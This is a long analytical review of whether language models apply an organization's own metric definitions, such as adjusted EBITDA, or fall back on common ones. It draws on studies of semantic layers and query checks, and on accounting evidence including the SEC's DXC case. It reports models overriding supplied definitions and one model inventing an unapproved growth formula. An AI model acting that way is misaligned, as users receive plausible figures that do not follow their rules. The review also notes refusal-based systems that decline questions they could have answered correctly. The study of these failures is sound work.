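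Telling the models which source to use had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told them to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", and all five followed the contrary sentence every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. The models had not already answered in this test, so the results do not show that such an instruction would also make a model change a first reply of 70.

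Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that an instruction of this kind does not always work. They varied the task while keeping the disputed facts the same. Models copied a sentence from a passage about equally well whether or not the passage agreed with what they had learned. When they had to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2, added in a later version of the paper, lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible, such as one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

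A company could easily misread a test because of this difference between tasks. Someone checking whether the model has taken in the policy may ask it to repeat the rule on stock compensation. Models handle this kind of copying well, but a correct reply does not establish that the model will follow the rule when it calculates the metric.

Learned knowledge can also affect a model that checks another model's work. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether answers matched a reference. It marked one matching answer wrong because the source passage gave dangerous advice on toothache. In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Caltech raises a similar concern about models that label online posts, since a model may confidently apply its own definition of toxicity. A model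 that reviews financial figures could similarly reject the correct 60 because its learned definition gives 70.

### What happens inside the network

Most layers of a language model have two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position in the text. Feed-forward modules then transform the information there, and they hold much of what the model learned in training. When a model lists the adjustments to EBITDA, attention can bring forward the policy's ban on adding back stock compensation, while the feed-forward modules can push the model toward the usual next line, which adds it back.

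Jeripity Venkata summarizes research that found two ways this process can favor the learned answer. Heads that specialize in copying material from the prompt may fail to retain it while the model writes its answer. Feed-forward modules may also add so much learned information that it overwrites what the heads copied. Zhongxiang Sun and others tested both effects by intervening in the network, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads mainly recall learned facts while others mainly carry information from the prompt. But few heads do only one of these jobs, so switching off the heads that recall learned facts would not cleanly remove the common definition.

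Learned knowledge does not always override the text in a prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that in more than 60% of cases, unrelated text in the prompt stopped models from giving an answer they had learned. A passage about medieval poetry could stop a model from naming the director of a film. These mechanisms explain how a model could use the common definition instead of the organization's own, but they do not imply that it usually does.

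If learned knowledge were overriding the prompt, strengthening the prompt's influence should reduce errors. One method, contrastive decoding, compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied text and favors the words that the text makes more likely. Wu and Xiao tried it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,200 questions about commercial contracts. With relevant definitions in the prompt, accuracy was 81.6% with the method and 81.8% without it. When the prompt contained only passages found by a search, the method lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. For this model and these questions, the remaining errors do not seem to occur mainly because the model gives the supplied text too little weight.

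### From facts and words to formulas

A company's definition should be easier for a model to follow than a contrary fact. A document that names the wrong director of *The Dark Knight* is false, so a model has good reason to discount it. The policy on stock compensation can't be false in that way, because the company decides what its own metric includes. The policy works as an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It is also plausible, unlike the dance party on the Martian moon. In the translation study, models used the new meaning slightly more often (80% of the time) when both meanings belonged to the same category and suited the sentence.

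Contracts are a closer comparison than film directors, since they give ordinary words special meanings that readers have to apply. In one agreement that Wu and Xiao used, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in a particular exhibit. Without that definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly concluded that a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that wasn't listed. It corrected the error when given the definition. On 671 questions built around such definitions, accuracy was 77.2% without the definition and 98.2% with the contract's original wording. A model-written summary of the definition raised accuracy only to 90.3%, which is a reason to quote a policy in full.

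A second set of 1,500 contract questions gave a much less encouraging result. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 wrong without the definition and still got 157 of those wrong with it. The model could have kept using the usual meaning, but some definitions also referred to missing exhibits, and some questions were faulty. Adding the definition also turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. A return to the usual meaning can't easily explain those errors, because the model had answered correctly before it saw the special definition.

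Redefine may exaggerate the difficulty for weaker models, since it may be harder for a model to treat π as 462 than to learn that a restaurant group uses a word in a special way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed only 63.0% of the redefinitions, but its predecessor, V4 Flash, answered 96.6% of the questions about the trading desk and restaurant group correctly when it had the definitions. Some of those questions shared telltale words with the definition, but V4 Flash still scored 91.1% on 180 questions that passed a check for such overlaps.

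However, a metric usually combines several rules, and the model has to apply all of them. The service revenue of the vehicle dealers in *GROUND* requires six: the right formula, four conditions on the repair orders and the right date. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all six right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 99.8% per rule, the figure is 99%. Real errors are probably not independent, but the example shows why a good score on single words does not guarantee a good score on formulas.

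A local definition also tends to agree with the common one on most points. In the Redefine example, a model that doesn't apply the instruction gives an answer that reflects none of the new definition. With adjusted EBITDA, the two definitions differ only on stock compensation, so a model can follow most of the policy and still add that item back, as the common definition does. None of these experiments tested such a case. Models fail on some financial formulas they are given, but a wrong answer supports this view only if it matches the common definition. In the example, that means counting answers of 70 separately from other wrong answers, as researchers studying factual conflicts do when they calculate a "memorization ratio".

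## The view that software should enforce the definition

The third view is that a company should use software, rather than the model, to apply the rules in a definition. The company can store its formula for adjusted EBITDA as code, so the model only has to work out that the manager wants adjusted EBITDA for a particular year. The software then adds 40, 15 and 5.

The answer is 60 regardless of what the model learned about stock compensation, because the model never writes the line that would add it back. The method therefore works whether the model lacked the company's definition or would have overridden it. The same request gives the same number every time, and an accountant can review one stored formula instead of a new query for each question. Dave and colleagues describe the model's task as easier, because it matches a question to a limited set of approved terms instead of translating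 any sentence into any query.

Filters may benefit most from enforcement. According to AtScale's *How Anthropic's AI Accuracy Went from 21% to 95%*, Anthropic found that letting the model write its own filters, such as the rule for which accounts are fraudulent, was its largest source of wrong answers. AtScale sells semantic layers, so it has a reason to stress this, but LinkedIn's engineers also found that wrong filters were their chatbot's most common error.

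### From question to answer

Suppose a manager at the vehicle dealers asks, "What was service revenue last month?" In a system that compiles queries, meaning that software builds them from stored definitions, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model picks out the business terms in the question, here "service revenue" and "last month".
2. It chooses an approved metric and any dimensions, which are categories such as month or region that filter or divide the figures. Its output is a short request, for example service revenue for June 2026.
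3. Software looks up the metric's formula, filters and table links and assembles the SQL query. The same request always produces the same query.
4. Software checks the request and the query. It may check that the metric can be divided by region, for instance, or that this manager may see the data.
5. The database runs the query and the manager gets a number. If no approved metric fits or a check fails, the manager gets a refusal or a question instead.

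The model uses its judgment only in the first two steps. Other systems leave more to it, as the table shows for adjusted EBITDA.

| How the system uses the definition | Who writes the query | If the model tries to add back stock compensation |
|---|---|---|
| As text in the prompt | The model | Nothing stops it |
| As a check on the finished query | The model | Software can reject the query and ask for another |
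| As code that builds the query | Software | The model has no means of doing so |

The document that Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested on the Contoso data belongs in the first row, and *GROUND* belongs in the second.

Some systems combine these methods. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026) describe one in which software compiles small queries from approved definitions. The model copies column names and formulas from these queries into a final query that it writes itself. The system answered 515 of 547 questions correctly (94.15%) on Spider2-snow, a hard text-to-SQL benchmark. The model writes the final query because the compiler can't express some complex calculations, but the model could alter an approved formula while copying it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not guarantee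 the part the model writes.

### Checking a query after the model writes it

*GROUND* gives the model approved definitions, lets it write SQL, and checks the query before running it. There are seven checks:

- The tables and columns exist.
- The formula matches the approved one.
- The query links tables only in approved ways.
- It counts the right unit, such as orders and not lines of orders.
- It includes every required filter.
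- It stays within the data the user may see.
- It does not read far more data than it needs.

If a query fails, the software lists its faults, and the model can revise the query up to three times. The model can also decline to answer.

The main test used 100 questions about invented data for vehicle dealers. The model was supposed to respond with a query to 82 of them and to decline or ask for clarification on the other 18. Claude Opus 4.8 responded to all 100 in four setups, which differed in what the model received and whether software checked its work.

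| | Table layout only | Retrieved table descriptions | Definitions supplied | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong unit counted | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Required filter missing | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Access rule broken | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
| Correct values (82 questions) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

Given only the table layout, the model returned no correct values, but the formula check flagged just 1% of its answers. For service revenue, the model used the right formula but left out the required conditions and the limit on which regions the manager could see.

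Supplying the definitions as text removed the formula, unit and filter errors. The model followed the definitions without enforcement, so for this model and these questions, the result supports the first view at least as much as the third.

Much of the remaining gap, from 50% to 95%, concerns access rules. If a manager may see only the West region, a correct total covers only the West. The setup with definitions alone did not include this limit, so the model often added up every region. The full system supplied the access rule, the approved table links, and advice on dates and ambiguous terms, and it also checked the queries.

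The paper concludes that definitions alone cannot protect restricted data and that software must enforce the access rule. The results support the first claim, but the test could not establish the second, because no setup gave the model the access rule without the checks. The full system triggered a revision on only 9 of the 82 questions. The model's first query passed every check on the other 73, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than the checks.

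Another objection is that *GROUND* is scored by its own checks. The same software that sends a faulty query back also counts the faults at the end, so a score of zero is partly a result of the design. Software also generated 70 of the reference answers from the same store of definitions. The paper concedes that this arrangement favors the system.

The paper responds with a second test on 271,718 real vehicle safety complaints from a US government agency. This time the author wrote the reference queries for 40 questions by hand, directly against the database. The full system returned all the correct values, compared with 65% for the table layout alone and 68% with definitions supplied. In three later runs with the same model, it averaged 97%. These results answer the objection about the values, but the zero error counts still depend on the system's own checks, which partly search for patterns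 in the query's text and can miss violations.

In the second test, too, some queries must have broken the definition without changing the result, because with only the table layout provided, 73% of answers lacked a required filter, yet 65% of values were correct. This is the difference Zhu and colleagues described between agreeing with a definition and conforming to it.

A third test used 40 questions designed to cause failures, 16 of them about metrics that sounded plausible but had no approved definition. Four models from three developers each attempted the set three times. With the full system, none omitted a required filter or broke an access rule. But when asked for "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8, which the paper treats as the strongest of the four, invented a growth formula on all three runs. The software could compare a formula with an approved one, but it relied on the model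 to detect when none existed.

Enforcement did not make weak models accurate. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, returned correct values for only 25% of the questions with the full system, compared with an average of 32% without approved definitions or checks. GPT-5.2 scored 60% with the full system and had averaged 61% without the definitions or checks.

### Letting software write the query

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer that compiles queries with an engine called MetricFlow. Two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared it with models that wrote their own SQL. They took 11 questions from the insurance benchmark that Sequeda and colleagues had created and ran each one 20 times per model.

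| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, own SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6, semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, own SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, all 11 questions | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| The 8 questions the layer covered | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| The 3 questions it did not cover | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With better-prepared tables, all 11 | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

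With the original tables, the layer scored perfectly on eight questions but could not answer three, because they required longer chains of table links than MetricFlow could build. Ganz and Perigaud then had a model write three additional tables that combined some of the originals, which allowed the layer to cover every question. The new tables also raised the scores of the models writing their own SQL by 20 to 25 points, more than the layer's remaining lead of 8 to 16 points.

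Ganz and Perigaud stress that a model writing SQL tends to fail by returning a plausible wrong number, whereas the layer returns an error message when it cannot answer. They go too far in adding that the layer never returns wrong data without warning, since their guarantee applies only if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% through the layer on questions the layer could answer. Because software wrote the queries, the failures presumably began with the model's request.

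The benchmark is small, and systems can now get every question right. Muller-Molina, writing for the rival company Bodo, reports 220 correct answers in 220 runs without anyone modeling the data by hand. Software analyzed the tables and stored the links between them, and a model then wrote queries in a language simpler than SQL. Many of the questions also test whether a system can link tables, which has little to do with unusual definitions.

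Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, used a larger set of questions from the same insurance benchmark and restricted the model further. The model quotes phrases from the question, and software returns the approved terms and table links that fit them. The model then fills in a form that lists only those options. It can't name a table or column, or write SQL. Software reviews the form, builds the query and checks it. If the software rejects the attempt, the model can start again once.

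One question is about policies "sold by agent 2". The insurer's database records agents and policyholders in the same table, coded AG for an agent and PH for a policyholder. A model writing SQL could omit the code and include policies that the same person holds as a customer. In Ai's system, the approved link "sold" already contains the code AG, so the model cannot leave it out.

The compiler also prevents some double counting. Suppose a policy has two premium payments and three loss payments. A query that links both lists to the policy before adding them up produces six rows, so it counts each premium three times and each loss twice. The compiler adds up each list separately and then combines the totals.

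GPT-5.6 Luna answered 38 questions three times each. It was right on all three runs for 37 questions with the compiler and for 21 when it wrote SQL from the table layout. The 114 runs with the compiler included one refusal and no wrong answers. The runs without it included no refusals and 29 wrong answers, plus seven answers that another model judged right only because of the particular data.

Ai acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of compilation. The direct method had no business definitions, so missing information could explain much of the gap. Ai also developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark's questions and excluded six of them after seeing the results. With all 44 questions included, the score was 38 to 22.

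### Deciding whether to give a number

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) focuses on the decision to refuse a calculation. Its system stores the code for each financial formula in a "contract". The contract also records when the formula applies, what inputs it needs, what values are acceptable and which conventions the user must settle. The model picks one of four contracts found by a search, or rejects them all. If it picks one, it extracts the inputs from the question. Software stops the calculation if an input is missing or outside the accepted range, such as a loan interest rate of 6% entered as 6 instead of 0.06. Otherwise, the model judges whether the user still needs to settle any conventions. If not, software runs the contract's code.

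The researchers wrote 80 trap questions that should not produce a plain number. Twenty were missing an input, 20 contained an unacceptable value, 20 left a convention open and 20 asked for something out of scope. All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. The table shows how often each system gave a number anyway.

| | All traps | Traps with an open convention |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the contracts and writes a program | 48.8% | 95% |
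| Same, with a list of the types of check in the prompt | 27.5% | 80% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 21.7% |

Of these traps, open conventions most resemble substitution. If a question does not say which method a company uses to value its inventory, a model that assumes the usual one gives a number that looks right but may be wrong.

In another variant, Ko and colleagues showed the model each contract's rules as text, one stage at a time, and let it write the program itself. This variant gave a number on 8.8% of the traps, statistically indistinguishable from VerifiQuant's 10.4%, so VerifiQuant's advantage on the traps did not come from running the stored code. Text was enough when the model had to consider the rules in separate steps. The stored code did help with 250 ordinary questions, where VerifiQuant answered 84.0% and the variant 74.8%, mainly because some of the programs the model wrote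 failed to run.

On those ordinary questions, the simplest system, a model that saw the contracts and wrote its own program, was the most accurate. It got 96.8% right, compared with 81.2% for VerifiQuant, and the two gave wrong numbers about equally often (2.4% and 2.8%). VerifiQuant therefore missed many correct answers by not giving a number.

### Choosing the wrong approved metric

A company may keep two approved versions of adjusted EBITDA, one for its managers and another for its loan agreement. If the model picks the wrong version, the software will still calculate it correctly, and the user may trust the result more than an ordinary answer from a model because it comes from an approved formula.

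In the test of 40 real business questions at China Unicom, *UniDataAgent* got 95.0% right with structured definitions, compared with 72.5% for a system that retrieved business documents. It improved most on questions that compared all the provinces or combined several metrics, and it made no errors on those. Both of its mistakes were on questions that depended on choosing the right metric, population or period.

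Choosing the right formula can become harder as a company approves more metrics. Ko and colleagues expanded their library from 25 formulas to 188 and tested questions whose formula was absent. Because the model had a larger number of similar formulas to choose from, the share of questions it answered with a wrong number rose, though not steadily, from 2.2% to 4.8%. For a question about last-in, first-out inventory costing, the software found only a first-in, first-out formula, which the model rejected. Accepting it would have substituted one accounting method for another.

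Stronger models still make mistakes of this kind. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, on two benchmarks of data questions. More than 60% of the model's remaining failures came from misreading what something meant, including choosing the wrong metric, table or identifier. *GROUND* shows the user the definition and filters behind each answer, so someone who knows the right metric may notice the error.

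### Questions the layer does not cover

A system that refuses to answer when it lacks a formula can miss questions that another model would answer correctly. Ko and colleagues reduced their library to 50 formulas and asked 199 questions that needed formulas outside it. VerifiQuant answered 7.0% correctly, while the model that wrote its own programs answered 95.0% correctly. Refusing barely reduced wrong answers, since VerifiQuant gave wrong numbers on 4.0% of the questions and the other model on 4.5%.

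However, the missing formulas were standard, and the model already knew them. When a company defines a metric in its own way, the formula the model knows is the common one, so an answer from learned knowledge would often be wrong. Refusal should be more useful for such metrics, but this experiment can't show by how much.

A layer can also fail to find a formula it has. Five people trained in finance judged that 34 of 80 newly written questions should get a numerical answer, and VerifiQuant answered seven of them. For 17 of the other 27, the library had no suitable contract. For another seven, it had one, but the search did not rank it among the top four.

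Some companies let the model write its own SQL when the layer has no answer. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested such a system on 180 questions about invented software licenses. Its store covered only nine of the 22 measures the questions required, so 109 questions went to the model. Those questions accounted for most of the reasoning errors, 49 to 53 of the 51 to 69 in each run. The researchers attribute this to gaps in their store rather than to a flaw in the general design.

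The same thing could happen in any semantic layer with a fallback. If the layer lacks the company's adjusted EBITDA, the model may calculate the common version and show it on the same screen as the approved figures. Ganz and Perigaud recommend a semantic layer for figures that go to boards and auditors, and model-written SQL for exploration. That division works only if users can see which method produced each number.

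### Wrong and outdated entries

A model that writes its own formulas may get some answers wrong and others right, but a wrong or outdated entry in a semantic layer gives everyone the same wrong number, so comparing two reports will not reveal the error. The checks will still pass, because they compare the query with that entry.

VerifiQuant checks a user's inputs against the contract but does not check the contract itself at run time. Models wrote all 250 contracts from reference code and sample questions. Audits before the tests caught three that returned a series of numbers instead of a single number, but a later check found another faulty contract, which treated a required input as optional.

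Entries can also become too closely fitted to a test. Kim and colleagues warn that people who edit a semantic layer to raise its benchmark score may write descriptions that give away the answers to known questions. The score would then rise even if the layer became worse at handling new questions.

Two systems may also use different versions of an entry. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial data platform where nothing ensured that all the AI agents had the same definitions, so one could use version 1 while another used version 2. Patel and colleagues add that changing one definition can invalidate others that depend on it, and that these dependencies often go unrecorded. They consider keeping such entries consistent an unsolved problem. Consistency also depends partly on who may approve and change a definition, which accountants handle with formal controls.

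In Singh and colleagues' test, refreshing stored data on a schedule reduced outdated answers from 45 to 4 over 28 days. But updating the data does not solve this problem, because applying an old formula to new data still produces a figure based on the old definition.

### Cost and the alternative of better text

*GROUND* used about five times as much text per question as the model with only the table layout, and took about 1.3 times as long. Most of the extra text was definitions, which a company can store and reuse at a lower price. Building the layer also takes work. China Unicom's system produced definitions for 27 tables in a few hours, compared with about a week by hand, but experts at the company still review the uncertain entries.

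Ai suggests that compilation is worthwhile when many questions use the same stable definitions, the queries are complicated, and a plausible wrong answer would be expensive. Adjusted EBITDA in a loan agreement is a good example. For occasional questions about simple data, Ai thinks it is better to put the definitions in the prompt and have the model write the SQL.

Written rules alone can produce very high scores. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes a system that correctly answered all 445 test questions about payment fees. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, looked up the rules as needed and wrote its own SQL. But MotherDuck, a database company, had revised the rules on those same questions until no errors remained, and had excluded five more questions because it considered their reference answers wrong. It expects a different model to score lower with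 the same rules, perhaps 90% or 98%. Code that calculates a metric gives the same result whichever model selects the metric.

As models improve, companies may need less software to help the models write queries. Patel and colleagues found that the specialized data system beat a general coding agent on one benchmark when both used o3, a model from early 2025. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was clearly better on both benchmarks. It still didn't know the particular data, and letting it write notes from 12 sample questions raised its accuracy on the remaining questions in one benchmark by 19 points. Those notes were plain text in the prompt, so nothing forced the model to follow them.

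## The view from accounting that every preparer's definitions drift

Suppose the company in the EBITDA example hires an analyst from a technology firm where everyone added stock compensation back. The analyst receives the company's policy, skims it and reports 70. The company will ask why nobody checked the calculation against the policy before the figure went out. It is unlikely to investigate whether the analyst overlooked the rule or fell back on an old habit.

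On the fourth view, a model that reports 70 is one more preparer whose work needs checking. People's definitions drift too, yet investors and lenders rely on their figures because rules govern how companies define a metric, explain changes to it and review the result. These rules apply whether an error comes from ignorance, habit or a wish to look better. A company could therefore control a model's errors without first finding out whether the model lacked the company's definition or overrode it.

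This argument assumes that people make the same error as models and that the rules restrain them. The accounting evidence partly supports both assumptions.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Accountants call figures inconsistent in several situations, which are easy to confuse. The table applies them to adjusted EBITDA.

| | Example | Does the figure follow the company's own definition? |
|---|---|---|
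| Drift over time | A company counts stock compensation as a cost in 2026 and adds it back in 2027 | Yes, in both years |
| Difference between companies | One company adds stock compensation back and its competitor does not | Yes, at both companies |
| Departure from a stated definition | A company's policy forbids adding stock compensation back, but its accountants do so | No |

When definitions vary over time or from one company to another, comparisons between those years or companies are misleading, but each figure can still be correct under the definition its preparer was supposed to use. A figure is wrong when its preparer departs from that definition, and only this case closely resembles an AI system substituting the common definition for the organization's own.

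A model can substitute the wrong definition of a metric only because companies define it differently. But these differences are not errors, and evidence that they are common does not show that people often break their own rules.

### How often definitions change

The most direct count concerns same-store sales. For *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings*, Givoly, Li and colleagues (2019) collected retailers' definitions by hand from more than 1,300 annual reports. Their sample had 2,829 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 177 retailers.

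The annual report did not explain the calculation in 400 firm-quarters (14%). The definition differed from the previous year's in 222 of the remaining 2,429 (9%). All the changes came from 16 of the 160 retailers that disclosed a definition, an average of about 14 quarters each. Most retailers therefore kept one definition, and a few changed theirs repeatedly.

The researchers looked at which stores a retailer included in the metric, so they could have missed changes to other rules, such as whether online orders counted. They also relied on what retailers published, so they would have missed a new calculation if the retailer didn't update its description.

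Changing the minimum age at which a store is counted can visibly affect the metric. In this invented example, the newer stores were busy when they opened but have since slowed.

| Stores | Sales in the quarter last year | Sales in the quarter this year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at least 18 months | 200 | 204 | 2% |
| Open 12 to 17 months | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| All stores open at least 12 months | 220 | 220 | 0% |

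If the retailer raises the minimum from 12 months to 18, its same-store growth rises from zero to 2% without any extra sales. Givoly and colleagues cite a 2010 book by Schilit and Perler that warns of exactly this change.

A retailer could also make the same change honestly, because sales at new stores are erratic and can obscure the trend at established ones. The study offers some support for this. It measured share price moves when a retailer's same-store growth differed from analysts' forecasts. Among retailers with a minimum of 12 or 13 months, the three-day return was 3.7 percentage points higher after the best third of surprises than after the worst third. With a minimum of 14 months or more, the gap was 6.7 points. Investors seem to have found the longer minimum more informative, although the retailers that used it may have differed in other ways.

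The evidence that changing a definition makes the metric less useful is mixed. Analysts normally raised their forecasts of next-quarter earnings after good same-store sales and lowered them after bad ones, but they barely did so in years when the retailer had changed its definition. Share prices still reacted about as strongly as usual in those years.

Leaving out the definition had a clearer effect on share prices. The gap in returns between good and bad surprises was 4.8 points when the retailer explained its calculation and 1.4 points when it did not. Givoly and colleagues conclude that standard definitions are needed. Their results are stronger evidence for publishing a definition and keeping to it, because the study did not test the effect of every retailer using the same one.

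Drift is harder to count in adjusted earnings because the items a company excludes depend partly on what happened that year. A company that closes a plant in 2026 and none in 2027 will exclude restructuring costs only in 2026, even if its definition stays the same. Someone comparing the two lists of adjustments could mistake this for a change in the definition.

Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, recorded what companies excluded from adjusted earnings per share. They randomly sampled 50 companies for the fourth quarter of every second year from 2003 to 2023, for a total of 550 firm-quarters. In the earlier years, the largest exclusions included irregular items such as legal settlements and the cost of retiring debt early. More recently, they included recurring items such as stock compensation and the amortization of intangible assets such as patents. "Adjusted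 earnings" therefore now leaves out more of the ordinary cost of running a business. Because they drew a new sample for each year, the results show a shift in general practice but not how many individual companies changed their definitions.

### How far companies differ

Retailers defined same-store sales differently, even when they disclosed their definitions. The table shows how long they required a store to be open before counting it, and the share of the 2,429 firm-quarters with each requirement.

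| Minimum time open | Share of firm-quarters |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 46% |
| 13 months | 22% |
| 14 months | 10% |
| 15 months | 11% |
| 18 months | 6% |
| 24 months | 4% |
| Other periods | About 2% |

So the most common definition, 12 months, accounted for slightly less than half. A model that always used it would be wrong more than half the time, even though no other single definition would do better.

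Plain EBITDA varies too, although its name appears to specify the formula. Staff at the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, reviewed a sample of public companies that report it. FASB's *Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities* (2024) describes differences in what the companies meant by earnings, interest, depreciation and amortization. Some included interest income in "interest" and others did not. Some left out the share of profit that belongs to outside owners of a subsidiary.

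Two hypothetical companies each have net income of 50, taxes of 10, and depreciation and amortization of 15. Each also paid 8 in interest and received 3. The first adds back the 8 it paid and calculates EBITDA of 83, while the second adds back net interest of 5 and calculates 80. Neither has made any of the discretionary adjustments that "adjusted" EBITDA allows.

The definition of adjusted earnings per share varies even more. According to Ashby and colleagues, the most common exclusion in recent years was the amortization of intangible assets, which appeared in only 38.5% of firm-quarters. Restructuring costs appeared in 34.6% and stock compensation in 34.3%. More than a third of firm-quarters contained at least one exclusion too unusual to have its own category. The percentages for individual items understate how many companies would exclude each item if it arose, because some had no such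 item to exclude. Even so, it is hard to identify one common definition, and a model's error might match a competitor's definition or an industry practice.

A company can also publish two versions of its adjusted earnings per share. Black, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Non-GAAP EPS in Earnings Announcements and Proxy Statements*, compared the figures that companies announced to investors with those in proxy statements, which inform shareholders about matters such as executive pay before they vote. They found systematic differences in what the two figures excluded. The announced figure was more closely linked to stock market pressures, and the proxy statement figure to contracts such as pay agreements. A company may have good reasons to measure performance differently for each purpose, but a reader who finds "adjusted earnings per share" in both documents could easily assume that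 the numbers should match.

### Whether the changes flatter the result

Companies' adjustments usually make their results look better. Calcbench's *2025 Non-GAAP Adjustments Report Is Here* (2025) found that 351 companies in the S&P 500 adjusted their net income or earnings per share for 2024. They made 2,249 adjustments worth $304 billion. For nearly 90% of the companies, adjusted net income was higher than the official figure.

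That does not mean that 90% of changes in definition make results look better. A company that has excluded amortization in the same way for ten years counts toward the 90%, though its definition has not drifted. Givoly and colleagues recorded when retailers changed their definitions, but did not report whether each change raised or lowered growth. These studies therefore do not show how often drift makes results look better.

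A changed definition can make a company's results look better or worse. Givoly and colleagues mention that in 2018 the SEC, the US securities regulator, pursued two providers of web hosting and online marketing for inflating subscriber growth by changing what counted as a "paying subscriber". NVIDIA, by contrast, lowered its adjusted profit when it decided to count stock compensation as a cost.

Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, describe two explanations for why managers adjust earnings. Managers may remove temporary items to show investors how the continuing business is doing, or they may want to hide poor results. Earlier studies that Jo and Yang cite found that managers mostly exclude expenses and losses and seldom exclude gains, which is hard to explain if they only want to remove temporary items.

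Researchers often test the honest explanation by measuring persistence, or how strongly an amount in one quarter is associated with later performance. If managers exclude only temporary items, the excluded amounts should be only weakly associated with later performance. Ashby and colleagues found that adjusted earnings were 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the items managers left out, so the adjustments did direct investors to the more lasting part of profit. But the persistence of the excluded items had more than doubled since 2003–12. Companies are leaving out more costs that matter for later results, and investors who ignore those costs will tend to overestimate those results.

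These incentives limit the comparison between preparers and models. A manager whose bonus depends on adjusted EBITDA gains from a generous definition, so a reviewer can look hardest at changes that raise the figure. But a model that substitutes the common definition can also lower the figure, for example when the company's policy allows an add-back that few others make. A reviewer who checked only for inflated figures would miss that error.

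### A departure from a stated definition: DXC Technology

The IT services company DXC Technology was formed in April 2017, when Computer Sciences Corporation merged with most of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's services business. Its adjusted profit excluded "transaction, separation and integration-related" costs. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), DXC told investors that these were the costs of integration planning, financing and advice connected with the merger and other acquisitions, and of separating its US public-sector business. This description stayed the same for two years.

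DXC's employees did not apply the company's public description of the category. Business units proposed costs for the category, and a financial planning group approved them. Approval removed a cost from the unit's internal results, which made the unit look more profitable. The group did not compare costs with the public description or require units to document why a cost qualified. DXC's controller's group, which was responsible for the published figures, had circulated several drafts of a policy on adjusted measures, but the company never adopted one.

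At the end of each quarter, the planning group sent the controller's group a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of cost items and little explanation. Some people in the planning group believed the controller's group decided which costs qualified, while the controller's reviewers believed the planning group had already vetted them.

Several of the excluded costs had little to do with a merger or separation:

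| Excluded cost | Problem |
|---|---|
| More than $38 million over six quarters for moving a data center | Before the merger, the landlord had said it would not renew the lease, so the move was necessary anyway |
| Consultants' work on research tax credits | The planning group called it standardizing the merged company's methods, but the contract was for finding more credits |
| Work to comply with a new lease-accounting standard | It was outside the public description |
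| Part of a legal settlement with a dismissed executive | It was outside the public description |

An assistant controller questioned tens of millions of dollars of these costs each quarter. During the review for July–September 2018, the assistant controller began an email with "I know I bring this up every quarter" and asked for a breakdown of items that included $19 million of internal labor. The assistant controller never received it, and DXC published its results anyway. The assistant controller raised the same concerns the next quarter and again got no answer.

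Asking for an explanation didn't always help. When the assistant controller asked about the data center, she or he was told that DXC was combining two older sites after the merger. This was true, but it left out the lease. A reviewer could have compared that explanation with the public definition, found that it fit, and approved the cost.

The SEC found that DXC had materially overstated its adjusted net income in three quarters:

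| Quarter | Reported | Overstated by at least | Share of reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | $573 million | $29 million | 5.1% |
| January–March 2019 | $589 million | $30 million | 5.1% |
| April–June 2019 | $472 million | $24 million | 5.1% |

In March 2023, DXC agreed to pay an $8 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found negligence and did not allege that anyone had set out to deceive investors. DXC also agreed to adopt a policy and to have qualified staff approve and document each type of adjustment. A committee would regularly compare the policy with the company's public descriptions and published figures, and DXC had to follow up on reviewers' objections. By then it had replaced nearly all the senior executives and finance leaders from the period in question.

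The case resembles substitution in several ways. The preparers used a looser definition than the written one that applied, and they reported the result under its usual label. The costs were real, so tracing them to the accounts would not have revealed the error. Each overstatement was small enough to look plausible.

However, DXC's employees decided item by item what counted as integration, and their units benefited when they decided generously. They were not replacing the company's definition of integration costs with a textbook one. The case also fits the first view almost as well as the fourth. The definition was in DXC's public filings, but the company gave the people who classified costs no guidance based on it. They resemble a model whose prompt lacks the policy more than one that has the policy and overrides it.

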